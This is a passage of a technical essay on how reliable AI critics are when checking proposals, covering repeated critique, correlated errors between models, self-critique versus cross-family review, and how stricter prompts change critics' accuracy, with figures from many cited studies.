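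3. A proposal with a visible flaw passes five rounds with probability 0.286⁵ = 0.0019. Across all unsound proposals, the probability of five passes is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.0019 = 0.301.
4. A sound proposal still passes five rounds with probability 0.590.
5. The ratio is 0.590 / 0.301 = 1.96. The odds become 1.96/9 = 0.218, and the probability of soundness is 17.9%.

In the batch of 1,000, about 59 sound proposals get through, along with 270 that have invisible flaws and one that has a visible flaw. After ten rounds, 35 sound proposals and all 270 with invisible flaws remain, so the probability that a surviving proposal is sound falls to 11.4%.

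| Passes in a row | Probability of soundness, independent errors | Probability of soundness, 30% of unsound proposals with invisible flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 26.5% | 20.1% |
| 3 | 39.3% | 20.4% |
| 5 | 67.7% | 17.9% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 11.4% |

The second and third rounds help a little because they remove most of the visible flaws. After that, the critic has almost nothing left to catch, but each round still wrongly fails a tenth of the remaining sound proposals. A proposal that passes twelve straight rounds has a 9.5% chance of being sound, which is lower than before the first round.

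Huang and Yang report that their verifier seldom misses a critical error, and that running it a few more times would very likely catch one it had missed. This is their impression from long use, and they give no measurements. In the example, their claim holds only for the visible flaws, which are mostly what a person watching the verifier would see.

The decline depends on the assumption that each round gives every sound proposal an independent 10% chance of failing. Suppose instead that the critic always fails the same one in ten sound proposals and always passes the rest. The single-round pass rate for sound proposals is still 90%, but 90 of them now survive any number of rounds, and the probability that a surviving proposal is sound rises towards 90/360, or 25%, and levels off. The calculation also assumes that nobody revises the proposals between rounds and that the critic never detects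 an invisible flaw.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, relaxes the last of these assumptions by letting the chance of a pass vary among sound proposals and among unsound ones. Many rounds can then eventually help, stop making a difference or do harm, depending on which group has more proposals that the critic almost always passes. In one of his numerical examples, half the answers are correct, and the critic on average passes 67% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The share of correct answers among the survivors peaks at 78.7% after five rounds and falls to 62.3% after twenty, when the independence formula would put it at almost 100%. Han tested his methods on simulated data, so his work shows the effects correlation can have but does not establish how much of it real critics have.

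### The limit on repeated critique

A majority vote rejects far fewer sound proposals. If a proposal needs only three passes out of five, 99% of the sound ones get through, and in the example with invisible flaws, a surviving proposal has a 21.5% chance of being sound. With more rounds, that chance approaches 27.0%, because the survivors would eventually be about 100 sound proposals and 270 with invisible flaws.

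No rule for combining verdicts from these copies can beat 27.0% by failing proposals the copies object to, because nobody ever objects to the 270. In general, the limit is

sound share / (sound share + unsound share × invisible share)

or 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) in the example. To reach even 50%, the invisible share would have to fall from 30% to 11%. Improving the critic's performance on visible flaws would not help with this, and neither would more copies. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for any group of critics with a common blind spot: if the target error rate is below the rate at which errors fall into the blind spot, people need a new source of evidence, such as a tool, a human expert or a formal check.

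Majority voting can also make accepted answers less reliable. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) constructs a case where 40% of answers are correct and most wrong answers have a 75% chance of passing each verifier call. A single call sometimes rejects such an answer, but a majority vote over many calls almost never does, because about three-quarters of the calls approve it. As the number of calls grows, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 56.1% to 50%.

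Andrew Brilliant's *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses information theory to state a more general limit. If critiques provide information about correctness only through a blind spot the critic shares with the generator, then any number of them provides no more information than knowing whether the proposal fell into that blind spot. This is a strong condition, and a critic that reliably catches visible flaws does not meet it. But Brilliant's warning about confidence applies more widely. Someone who multiplies the odds by 1.8 after each critique the proposal survives will be 97.5% sure after ten, whether or not the proposal is correct.

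### Why separate copies fail together

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. To make critical software more reliable, they had several teams write the same program without communicating, then ran all the versions and took a majority vote. They hoped the versions would fail independently, roughly as hardware components do when they wear out.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope was misplaced. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on a given input. Two teams that work entirely separately both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

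average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They compared the situation to tossing two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if the tosses were independent.

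For critics, the inputs are unsound proposals and a failure is accepting one, so θ is the probability that a critic accepts a given unsound proposal. In the running example, θ is 1 for 30% of the unsound proposals and 0.286 for the rest. Its average is 0.5 and its variance is 0.107, so an unsound proposal passes twice with probability 0.25 + 0.107, or 35.7%. This can happen even if the critics don't see each other's verdicts or share a conversation, as long as they find the same flaws hard to detect.

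To detect this problem, someone with a set of proposals known to be unsound can run the critic twice on each and see whether more than 25% pass both times. Han shows that two verdicts per proposal are enough to estimate the correlation, provided the errors are the generator's own, since a critic may be much better at spotting errors from other sources. Measuring the share of errors the critic always passes takes far more verdicts. In his simulations, five verdicts per error could barely distinguish a critic that always passes a tenth of the errors from one that passes those same errors 97% of the time, while fifty made the difference clear.

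Redundancy can improve reliability even when failures are dependent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. The results overwhelmingly ruled out independent failures, yet systems that used the majority output of three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. But those versions came from different programmers, whereas identical copies of one program contain the same design faults and so fail on the same inputs.

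### Agreement as a warning sign

In the example with invisible flaws, a sound proposal has only a 35% chance of surviving ten rounds without a false objection, while a proposal with an invisible flaw is certain to draw no objection. A record with no objections is therefore partly a sign of an invisible flaw. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found the same effect in a model of police line-ups. About half of witnesses in the model pick out a guilty suspect in a fair line-up, but 90% pick the suspect in a biased one, guilty or not. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three, because at least one of ten witnesses would be expected to miss a guilty suspect in a fair line-up.

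Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much agreement among AI judges is worth. Nine models from seven model families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a label as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes, according to a standard formula that uses the average correlation between the judges' errors.

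People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be due more to the human labels than to the models. Still, the models came from different companies, and copies of a single model would presumably share even more errors.

### Why an objection can weigh more than a pass

The same critic's fails are stronger evidence than its passes. It fails 10 of the 100 sound proposals and 450 of the 900 unsound ones, so a failed proposal has a 10 in 460 chance of being sound, or 2.2%. A fail divides the odds of soundness by 5, while a pass multiplies them by only 1.8, because the critic rarely fails a sound proposal but often passes an unsound one. A very harsh critic's passes would be stronger evidence than its fails. If it passed 20% of sound proposals and 1% of unsound ones, a pass would multiply the odds by 20 and a fail would hardly change them.

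These figures treat the verdict as a yes or no, but an objection also comes with a reason that somebody can check. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, had AI models look for errors in competition proofs. They then read objections to proofs that human graders had marked correct, all of which would count as false rejections if only the verdicts were compared. Of 20 such objections from OpenAI's GPT-5, nine identified critical errors that the graders had missed, nine concerned minor slips and two were nonsense. Of 20 from a much smaller model, 18 were nonsense.

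Repeated critique is therefore more useful for finding objections than for building confidence in the proposals that pass. In the example, five rounds produce an objection to all but one of the 630 proposals with visible flaws. They also produce false objections to 41 sound proposals, but a person who recognises those objections as mistaken can restore the proposals. Of the surviving proposals, 27% would then be sound, which is the highest share this critic can achieve. Raising that share requires a check that catches some of the 270 proposals whose flaws this critic cannot detect.

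### Searching in a different way

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team worked in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, so inputs that are hard for one team may be easy for another. A covariance then replaces the variance, and it measures whether teams using the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. If it is negative, the versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

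Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the idea to finding faults, which is closer to a critic's job. They used data from computer science students who had looked for 16 planted faults in two simulated railway signalling programs, some by reading the code and others by running tests. From the share of students who missed each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two rounds of reading would leave 24.4% of the faults undetected and two rounds of testing 30.6%. One round of each would leave 18.9%, slightly less than the 20.6% expected if the two methods missed faults independently.

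The combination did well because the two methods had different weaknesses. Readers missed 70% of the faults in code for labelling train routes, while testers missed only 29%. On the other faults, readers missed 33% and testers 55%.

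## Choosing the critic: the same model, a fresh session or another model

Someone who wants an AI critic with different weaknesses from the generator has four common options. The easiest is to ask for criticism in the conversation that produced the proposal. A *fresh session* uses the same model in a new conversation, so the critic doesn't see how the proposal came about. The other two options use a different model, either from the same *model family* (one developer's line of models that share data, design or training) or from another family.

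Two problems could make a critic too lenient. One is *self-preference*, a tendency to favour text because the model wrote it or would write something similar. The other is *shared ignorance*, where the critic and the generator lack the same knowledge or misread the problem in the same way. Hiding who wrote the proposal might reduce self-preference but won't help with shared ignorance, because the critic would miss the flaw whether or not the author was hidden.

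### Criticism within a family and across families

Lu and colleagues designed verifier gain, which measures how much a critic raises the share of correct solutions, to compare these options. Their main comparison used 21 of their 37 models, from four openly available families (Llama3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1). Each model solved problems from nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku to graduate science questions, and then judged answers from itself, from other models in its family and from other families. The critic received only the problem and the answer, so self-critique amounted to a fresh session.

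Self-critique produced the smallest gains, and critiques from a model in another family produced the largest. Self-critique added almost nothing for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, two families trained heavily in reasoning. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

One possible reason is that these models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1–2% of Llama3's and Qwen2.5's. If a model has already corrected the mistakes it can notice, a second check by the same model will find little. However, the search measured only how often the models wrote as though they were checking, not how often the checking worked.

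The comparison between families is also uneven, because a strong model criticising itself sees only a strong model's solutions, while its cross-family score averages over solvers of all strengths. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models as both generators and critics on 12 benchmarks, and found that a weak generator's errors are easier to detect than a strong one's. A weak generator also leaves more room for improvement. Some of the advantage of strong models as cross-family critics may therefore come from seeing solutions that are easier to criticise.

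Lu and colleagues measured how similar any two models' solutions were in wording and content. Critics accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, whether or not the two models came from the same family. This suggests choosing a critic that approaches problems differently from the model it checks, which a model from another developer may not.

Critics helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, where checking an answer can take much less work than finding it, and least with questions of fact, where the critic needs the same knowledge as the generator. A critic may catch an invalid step in a research proposal by working through it, but if the proposal rests on a mistaken belief about how training affects a model, a critic with the same belief will miss the mistake.

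### A fresh session can repeat the mistake

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a model criticising its own errors from the effect of differences in strength between models. They tested six small vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then judged its answer in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

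They weren't much more likely to accept correct answers than wrong ones. On a set of pathology questions called PathVQA, they accepted 73.8% of wrong answers, and the paper's other figures imply that they accepted 80.7% of correct ones. By Bayes' rule, acceptance on PathVQA multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only 0.807 / 0.738, or about 1.1.

To test whether the models were especially lenient with their own errors, rather than lenient in general, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written each answer. They adjusted for how lenient each critic was overall and how hard each model's errors were to spot. For all six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still higher when the critic had written it, by a factor of between 2.32 and 8.53.

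For example, if a critic accepts 60% of another model's wrong answers, its odds of accepting one are 1.5 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 2.32 gives a 78% acceptance rate for its own wrong answers, and multiplying them by 8.53 gives 93%.

Self-preference could explain this, but another of the experiments points to a different cause. Jin and colleagues had a model retry questions it had answered wrongly, in a fresh session and without showing it the earlier answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it. A model that would make the same mistake again may accept it even if it doesn't recognise its own work.

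Having a model solve the problem again is therefore a poor check. Jin and colleagues accepted an answer if the model's second attempt agreed with it, and this let through 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset. Asking the model whether the answer was correct worked better.

The verdicts also did not depend much on the images. When the researchers replaced each image with a similar one from the same dataset, the models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers and 70.4% of the correct answers they had accepted before.

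Mistaken verdicts like these can also block correction. Jin and colleagues ran a five-round loop in which a model answered, judged its answer, and used the verdict and explanation as feedback for the next attempt. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the answers that were wrong at the start were still wrong at the end but approved by the critic. The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, and average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

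### Asking for a detail that would settle the question

Jin and colleagues then designed a repair, MirageCheck, that uses the same model throughout. It rechecks only the answers that the model has accepted, in three stages:

1. **Contrast.** In a fresh session, the model answers the question without seeing the original answer. It then turns the disagreement between the two answers into a neutral question about the image. If one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, for example, the question might be which side the shadow is on.
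2. **Measure.** Another fresh session receives the image and this question, but neither answer, and records what the image shows.
3. **Bind.** The model sees the recorded observation and both answers in random order, and decides which one the observation supports. The original answer keeps its pass only if the observation supports it.

The second answer serves only to identify something in the image that could show which answer is wrong, and doesn't count as a vote against the first.

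Across the six models and five datasets, MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers on average, compared with 58.9% for the best competing method. The paper's abstract reports a smaller improvement, 14.6 percentage points, than these averages imply. MirageCheck also rejected more correct answers. On PathVQA, acceptance fell from 80.7% to 56.5% for correct answers and from 73.8% to 32.4% for wrong ones. Acceptance therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by about 1.7 instead of 1.1. On MedXpert-QA, the average of the accuracy on correct answers and the accuracy on wrong ones was slightly lower than with a plain verdict.

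In the five-round loop, MirageCheck cut the share of initially wrong answers that the critic falsely accepted at some point from 87.7% to 42.7%. These better verdicts stopped the loop from reducing average accuracy but didn't improve it, leaving it at 41.3%, about where it started.

The exact percentages probably don't apply to other kinds of work. In the researchers' comparison, the rate at which models accepted wrong answers was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical questions than on general ones. The method may transfer more easily. For a written proposal, the Contrast stage would produce something like the breaker's test case in the ELK game, a specific situation in which the proposal and a rival view lead to different results. But the Measure stage relies on examining the image, and an untested idea may offer nothing comparable.

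### Planted errors in code and documents

Unlike these experiments, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) included criticism in the original conversation, and it used longer pieces of work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, the same model then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Claude and three models from OpenAI and Google reviewed the results in 900 sessions, and a program matched the errors they reported with the planted ones.

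The table gives each reviewer's F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors it found with the share of its reported errors that were planted. Every reviewer except the one in the original session saw only the finished work.

| Reviewer | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Claude, original session | 27.1% |
| Claude, original session, second review | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh session | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% |
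| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% |

The fresh session scored 1.5 percentage points higher than the first review in the original session, too small a difference to rule out chance. A second review in the original session did significantly worse than the fresh session. GPT-5.4 had the highest score in the table, but its lead over Claude's fresh session wasn't statistically significant either.

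Combining the two models made more difference. In the first run, one fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). The difference is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 22.0 percentage points.

The second model may have helped because it was better at finding errors, rather than because it was different. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors on its own, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. On the 29 pieces of work where Song could compare the two pairings, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that wasn't significant.

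The two models missed some different errors. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found, for a combined total of 85. If their misses had been independent, the expected total would have been about 96. Each model was therefore more likely to miss an error if the other had missed it.

The better reviewer also depended on the material. Claude's fresh session scored 40.7% on code, higher than every review by another model, but 24.5% on tutorials, lower than all of them. Song didn't test these differences for statistical significance.

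Other models also raised objections based on gaps in their own knowledge. Song used a keyword search to attribute 187 of their 1,995 false alarms to such gaps. Most of the 187 claimed that some tool or feature did not exist. A developer who changes critics may therefore miss fewer errors but get more mistaken objections.

The study has serious limits, most of which Song states. It has one author, and Claude's review records contain no raw output to check them against. Song excluded one run because almost all of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. The matching program compared findings with descriptions in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found. The best mixed pair also came from the first run, and other combinations of runs found as few as 44.7% of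 the errors.

The errors in this experiment were planted rather than made by the generator while trying to be right, so the results are little evidence of whether Claude overlooks its own mistakes. They are better evidence of how much two reviewers add to each other.

### Different models, similar mistakes

A model from another company may have learned from much of the same text and absorbed the same misconceptions. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often different models make the same mistake in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the rate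 was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

Choosing a critic from another developer does little to guarantee that it will make different errors. Models from the same developer agreed on errors more often, but only by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard. Accuracy had a larger effect. More accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

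Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. This matters because two good models will often agree simply because both are right. In its basic form, the measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. They would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong option 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 1.3% of the time, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75% of questions, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.28. A score of zero would mean they agree no more often than models with unrelated mistakes would. The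 full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in each option.

Using this measure, Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers. They also had nine models judge answers written by 39 models, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of a large Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

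Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias", after the tendency of recruiters to prefer applicants like themselves. But a judge can produce this pattern without favouritism. If it makes the same mistakes as another model, it will mark that model's wrong answers as correct. The researchers acknowledge that they found a correlation and did not establish its cause.

An early software experiment gives reason for caution about relying on different authors. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes 27 programs written separately by students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work with each other. The programs had to decide whether radar reflections came from a threatening object. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment, and 23 of the 27 then gave correct results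 on more than 99.9% of the test cases. Yet on some inputs as many as eight programs failed together. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

### How far shared ignorance extends

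How much a second model can help depends on whether the first model's ignorance is limited to that model or common to many. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model makes every time. They had models answer general-knowledge and science questions, drew 15 further answers to each question, and picked out the cases where all the answers were wrong and meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more.

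Consistent errors are especially hard for self-critique to catch. Tan and colleagues asked each model whether its answer was true and measured how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores were 0.67 to 0.85 for errors that varied, but only 0.53 to 0.75 for consistent ones.

Most of these errors seemed to be specific to one model. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found. They looked only at questions both models got wrong, and their models chose answers from a short list. The 9.6% figure includes questions that Llama3.1-70B answered correctly, and the models wrote their answers freely.

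A second model helped detect the errors. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on a second model's internal activity as it processed the answer, and combined it with one trained on the original model's activity. For Llama3.1-8B's consistent errors on science questions, the combination raised the detection score from 0.79 to 0.87. The method requires access to the models' internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong, so it differs from asking another chatbot for its opinion.

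A model that applies concepts consistently is not necessarily a safer choice. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether ten frontier models applied 491 concepts the same way when writing an answer as when evaluating it. The more consistent models were also more vulnerable to mistakes in a clinical test. This is a correlation across only ten models, but it fits the results on repeated errors. A critic may agree with the generator because both are applying the same wrong concept.

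### When self-critique works

The disadvantage of self-critique varies by model. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to solve 80 recent mathematics competition problems. Human experts marked each of the 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions, and the models judged the same steps. GPT-5 was better than Gemini at finding errors in its own work.

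Gemini was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, but this may not reflect self-preference. GPT-5 also had the most difficulty with Gemini's solutions, so their errors may have been harder to find. The results for correct steps suggest a bias more strongly. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's. Ignorance of the same facts can't explain this difference, though Gemini may have found its own style of argument easier to follow.

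Some models were much better critics than others. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect steps. GPT-5 scored 86.5%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.6% and Llama-3.3-70B scored 54.3%. Llama's score was close to the 50% expected from guessing because weak critics approved nearly every step. Someone using GPT-5 would gain nothing by switching to Llama just to have a different model as the critic.

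Zhou and colleagues found that models that solve problems better are usually better critics. On easy problems, however, greater ability hardly improved a critic's performance. On problems of medium difficulty, performance rose steadily with ability, while on hard ones it rose little until the critic reached a certain level of ability. In some cases GPT-4o was no more useful as a critic than a much smaller model.

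Pandit and colleagues also report that all three models judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had solved correctly, and take this as evidence that checking is easier than solving. This is a low bar, because a critic that approved every step would be right about the correct steps and wrong about the rest, which would match the solving score. A higher score shows that the critic rejects more wrong steps than correct ones, but it may still miss many errors.

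Training can also improve self-critique. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen models on mathematics problems. They rewarded one version of each model for solving problems and another only for judging its own solutions correctly, then tested both as critics of a different model's solutions. Training in judging raised the smallest model's accuracy as a critic from 45.6% to 62.3%, and the other two models' by five to six percentage points. The effect of training in problem-solving ranged from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 4.4.

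So a model's weakness as its own critic comes partly from what developers have trained it to do. The models that learned to judge also solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them, and used fewer words. But the largest had only 7 billion parameters, and the training depended on an answer key to check their verdicts. Open research problems have no such key, so developers would have to train on problems with known answers and hope the skill carries over.

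### What each choice buys

Asking for criticism in the original session takes almost no effort, and the user's requirements are already in the conversation. This kind of review can catch slips, and in Song's experiment it did about as well as review in a fresh session. A second round in the same conversation is harder to justify, since it produced worse reviews than the first.

A fresh session is a sensible precaution because it costs little more and keeps the generator's earlier reasoning from influencing the critic, but it leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. Jin and colleagues' models repeated most of their errors even when their earlier answers were hidden. A different model from the same family has partly different knowledge. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, using one as the critic usually helped more than self-critique, though less than using a model from another family.

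A capable model from another family offers the best chance of finding flaws that the generator misses. In the previous section's example, copies of one critic could at best narrow the proposals to 100 sound ones and 270 with flaws the critic could not detect, so 27% would be sound. If a second model caught half of those 270 and wrongly rejected nothing, 135 flawed proposals would remain, and up to 43% of the survivors (100 of 235) would be sound. If the second model missed so many of the same flaws that it caught only a tenth of the 270, the limit would be 29%.

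If developers can run only one review, it makes sense to choose the critic that is best at finding errors in that kind of work, even if it is the generator itself. If they can run two, a strong critic from another model family is a better second choice than another copy of the first, provided its extra objections are not mostly mistaken. None of these experiments tested critics on proposals for open research problems, so developers would have to compare critics on such proposals themselves. They could collect unsound proposals that the generator wrote as real attempts, keep the ones it approves in a fresh session, and see which other critic finds the most flaws in them.

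## Setting the critic's strictness and judging its objections

A critic that passes too many flawed proposals can be told to be stricter. It will then usually reject more proposals, but it may not get better at telling sound ones from unsound ones. A stricter critic also raises more objections that are wrong, so somebody has to judge the objections as well as the proposals.

### What harsher instructions did to twelve models

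In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can recognise a badly designed research plan before anyone runs the experiments. They started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference whose reviewers score each paper for soundness. They kept papers on which confident reviewers agreed and dropped those with middling scores, which left 641 strong papers and 458 weak ones. A model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, leaving out the results. One weak proposal was to use the absolute-value function as a component of neural networks and test it only on images of handwritten digits.

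Twelve models judged all 1,099 proposals under two prompts. The standard prompt asked for a step-by-step justification and then a rating of high or low. The aggressive prompt also asked for a justification but told the models to choose "low" unless the evidence of rigour was clear and compelling, and to prefer "low" if information was incomplete or ambiguous.

With the standard prompt, the models on average passed 91.8% of the strong proposals but also 74.0% of the weak ones. With the aggressive prompt, they passed only 19.9% of the weak proposals, but also only 36.2% of the strong ones.

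Models reacted very differently to the aggressive prompt. GPT-5.4 had been the best at rejecting weak proposals under the standard prompt, but it rejected all 1,099 proposals under the aggressive one. This may be because a short summary of a research plan always leaves something out, so a model that takes the instruction literally always has grounds to reject it. Claude Opus 4.6 improved, and its macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to performance on strong and weak proposals, rose from 60.2% to 69.1%. The share of weak proposals it passed fell from 71.8% to 27.8%, while the share of strong ones fell from 97.2% to 66.4%.

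The models' judgments do depend on the content of a plan. When Ho and colleagues took 100 strong proposals and replaced their datasets and measures with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate under the standard prompt fell from 77% to 1%. The models mostly had trouble with the subtler mistakes that researchers actually make.

The labels are imperfect because the conference's reviewers read whole papers and may have marked some down for problems that only the results revealed. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw. Based on the published percentages, the experts disagreed with the reviewers on 67 proposals, 50 of which the reviewers had rated strong. Only one expert judged each proposal, so the study can't show how often two experts would agree. The benchmark also covers only one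 field, and its standard prompt describes a low rating partly as a "weak scientific contribution", which isn't the same as an unsound method.

The pattern is similar with the experts' labels, though. Under the standard prompt, the models passed 64.8% of the proposals the experts labeled unsound and 91.1% of those they labeled sound. Under the aggressive prompt, they passed 15.0% of the unsound proposals and 32.5% of the sound ones. The aggressive prompt also made the models fail 61.3% of the strong proposals whose papers the conference had selected for special presentation. The models were probably not just catching flaws the reviewers had missed.

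### Separating discernment from strictness

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study uncertain judgements, separates a critic's sensitivity from its threshold, which a pass rate mixes together. Suppose the critic's overall impression of each proposal is a number. Sound proposals get higher numbers on average than flawed ones, but the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity*, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The *threshold* is the number a proposal must reach to pass. Moving the threshold changes how many proposals pass but doesn't change the distance between the groups.

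Sensitivity can be calculated from two pass rates:

d′ = z(share of sound proposals passed) − z(share of unsound proposals passed)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Treating the averages of the twelve models as a single critic gives a sensitivity of 1.392 − 0.643, or about 0.75, under the standard prompt and −0.353 + 0.845, or about 0.49, under the aggressive prompt. With the experts' labels, sensitivity is higher under both prompts but also falls, from 0.97 to 0.58.

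The models' individual results are similar to the averages, which can mislead because they combine models with different thresholds. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, passed too few proposals under the aggressive prompt for their sensitivity to be calculated. Among the other ten models, sensitivity fell clearly in seven and hardly changed in three. Claude Opus 4.6's sensitivity fell from 1.33 to 1.01, so its higher F1 score came from a better-placed threshold, not better discrimination.

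The formula assumes that the critic's impressions of sound and unsound proposals are equally spread out. If they aren't, d′ can change when only the threshold has moved. It is safe to conclude that the aggressive prompt did not make the models more discerning, but it is harder to say whether it made them less discerning.

But a pass under the aggressive prompt is better evidence that a proposal is sound. The table applies Bayes' rule to the pass rates, again assuming that 10% of proposals are sound before the critique.

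| Critic and prompt | Weak passed | Strong passed | d′ | Chance of soundness after a pass | Chance of soundness after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, standard | 74.0% | 91.8% | 0.75 | 12.1% | 3.4% |
| Average, aggressive | 19.9% | 36.2% | 0.49 | 16.8% | 8.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 71.8% | 97.2% | 1.33 | 13.1% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, aggressive | 27.8% | 66.4% | 1.01 | 21.0% | 4.9% |
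| GPT-5.4, standard | 35.4% | 74.6% | 1.04 | 19.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.4, aggressive | 0% | 0% | – | no passes | 10.0% |

A higher threshold removes a larger share of weak proposals than of strong ones. On average, the aggressive prompt passed 39% as many strong proposals as the standard prompt did, but only 27% as many weak ones, so strong proposals made up a larger share of those that passed. However, a fail is less informative under the aggressive prompt. For the average critic, a fail under the standard prompt lowers the chance that a proposal is sound from 10% to 3.4%, while a fail under the aggressive prompt lowers it only to 8.1%. A fail from GPT-5.4 under the aggressive prompt gives no information about whether the proposal is sound.

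The stricter critic would have been more useful if it had kept its original sensitivity, a d′ of 0.75. At that sensitivity, a critic that passed 19.9% of weak proposals would pass about 46% of strong ones, and a pass would raise a proposal's chance of being sound to 20.5%.

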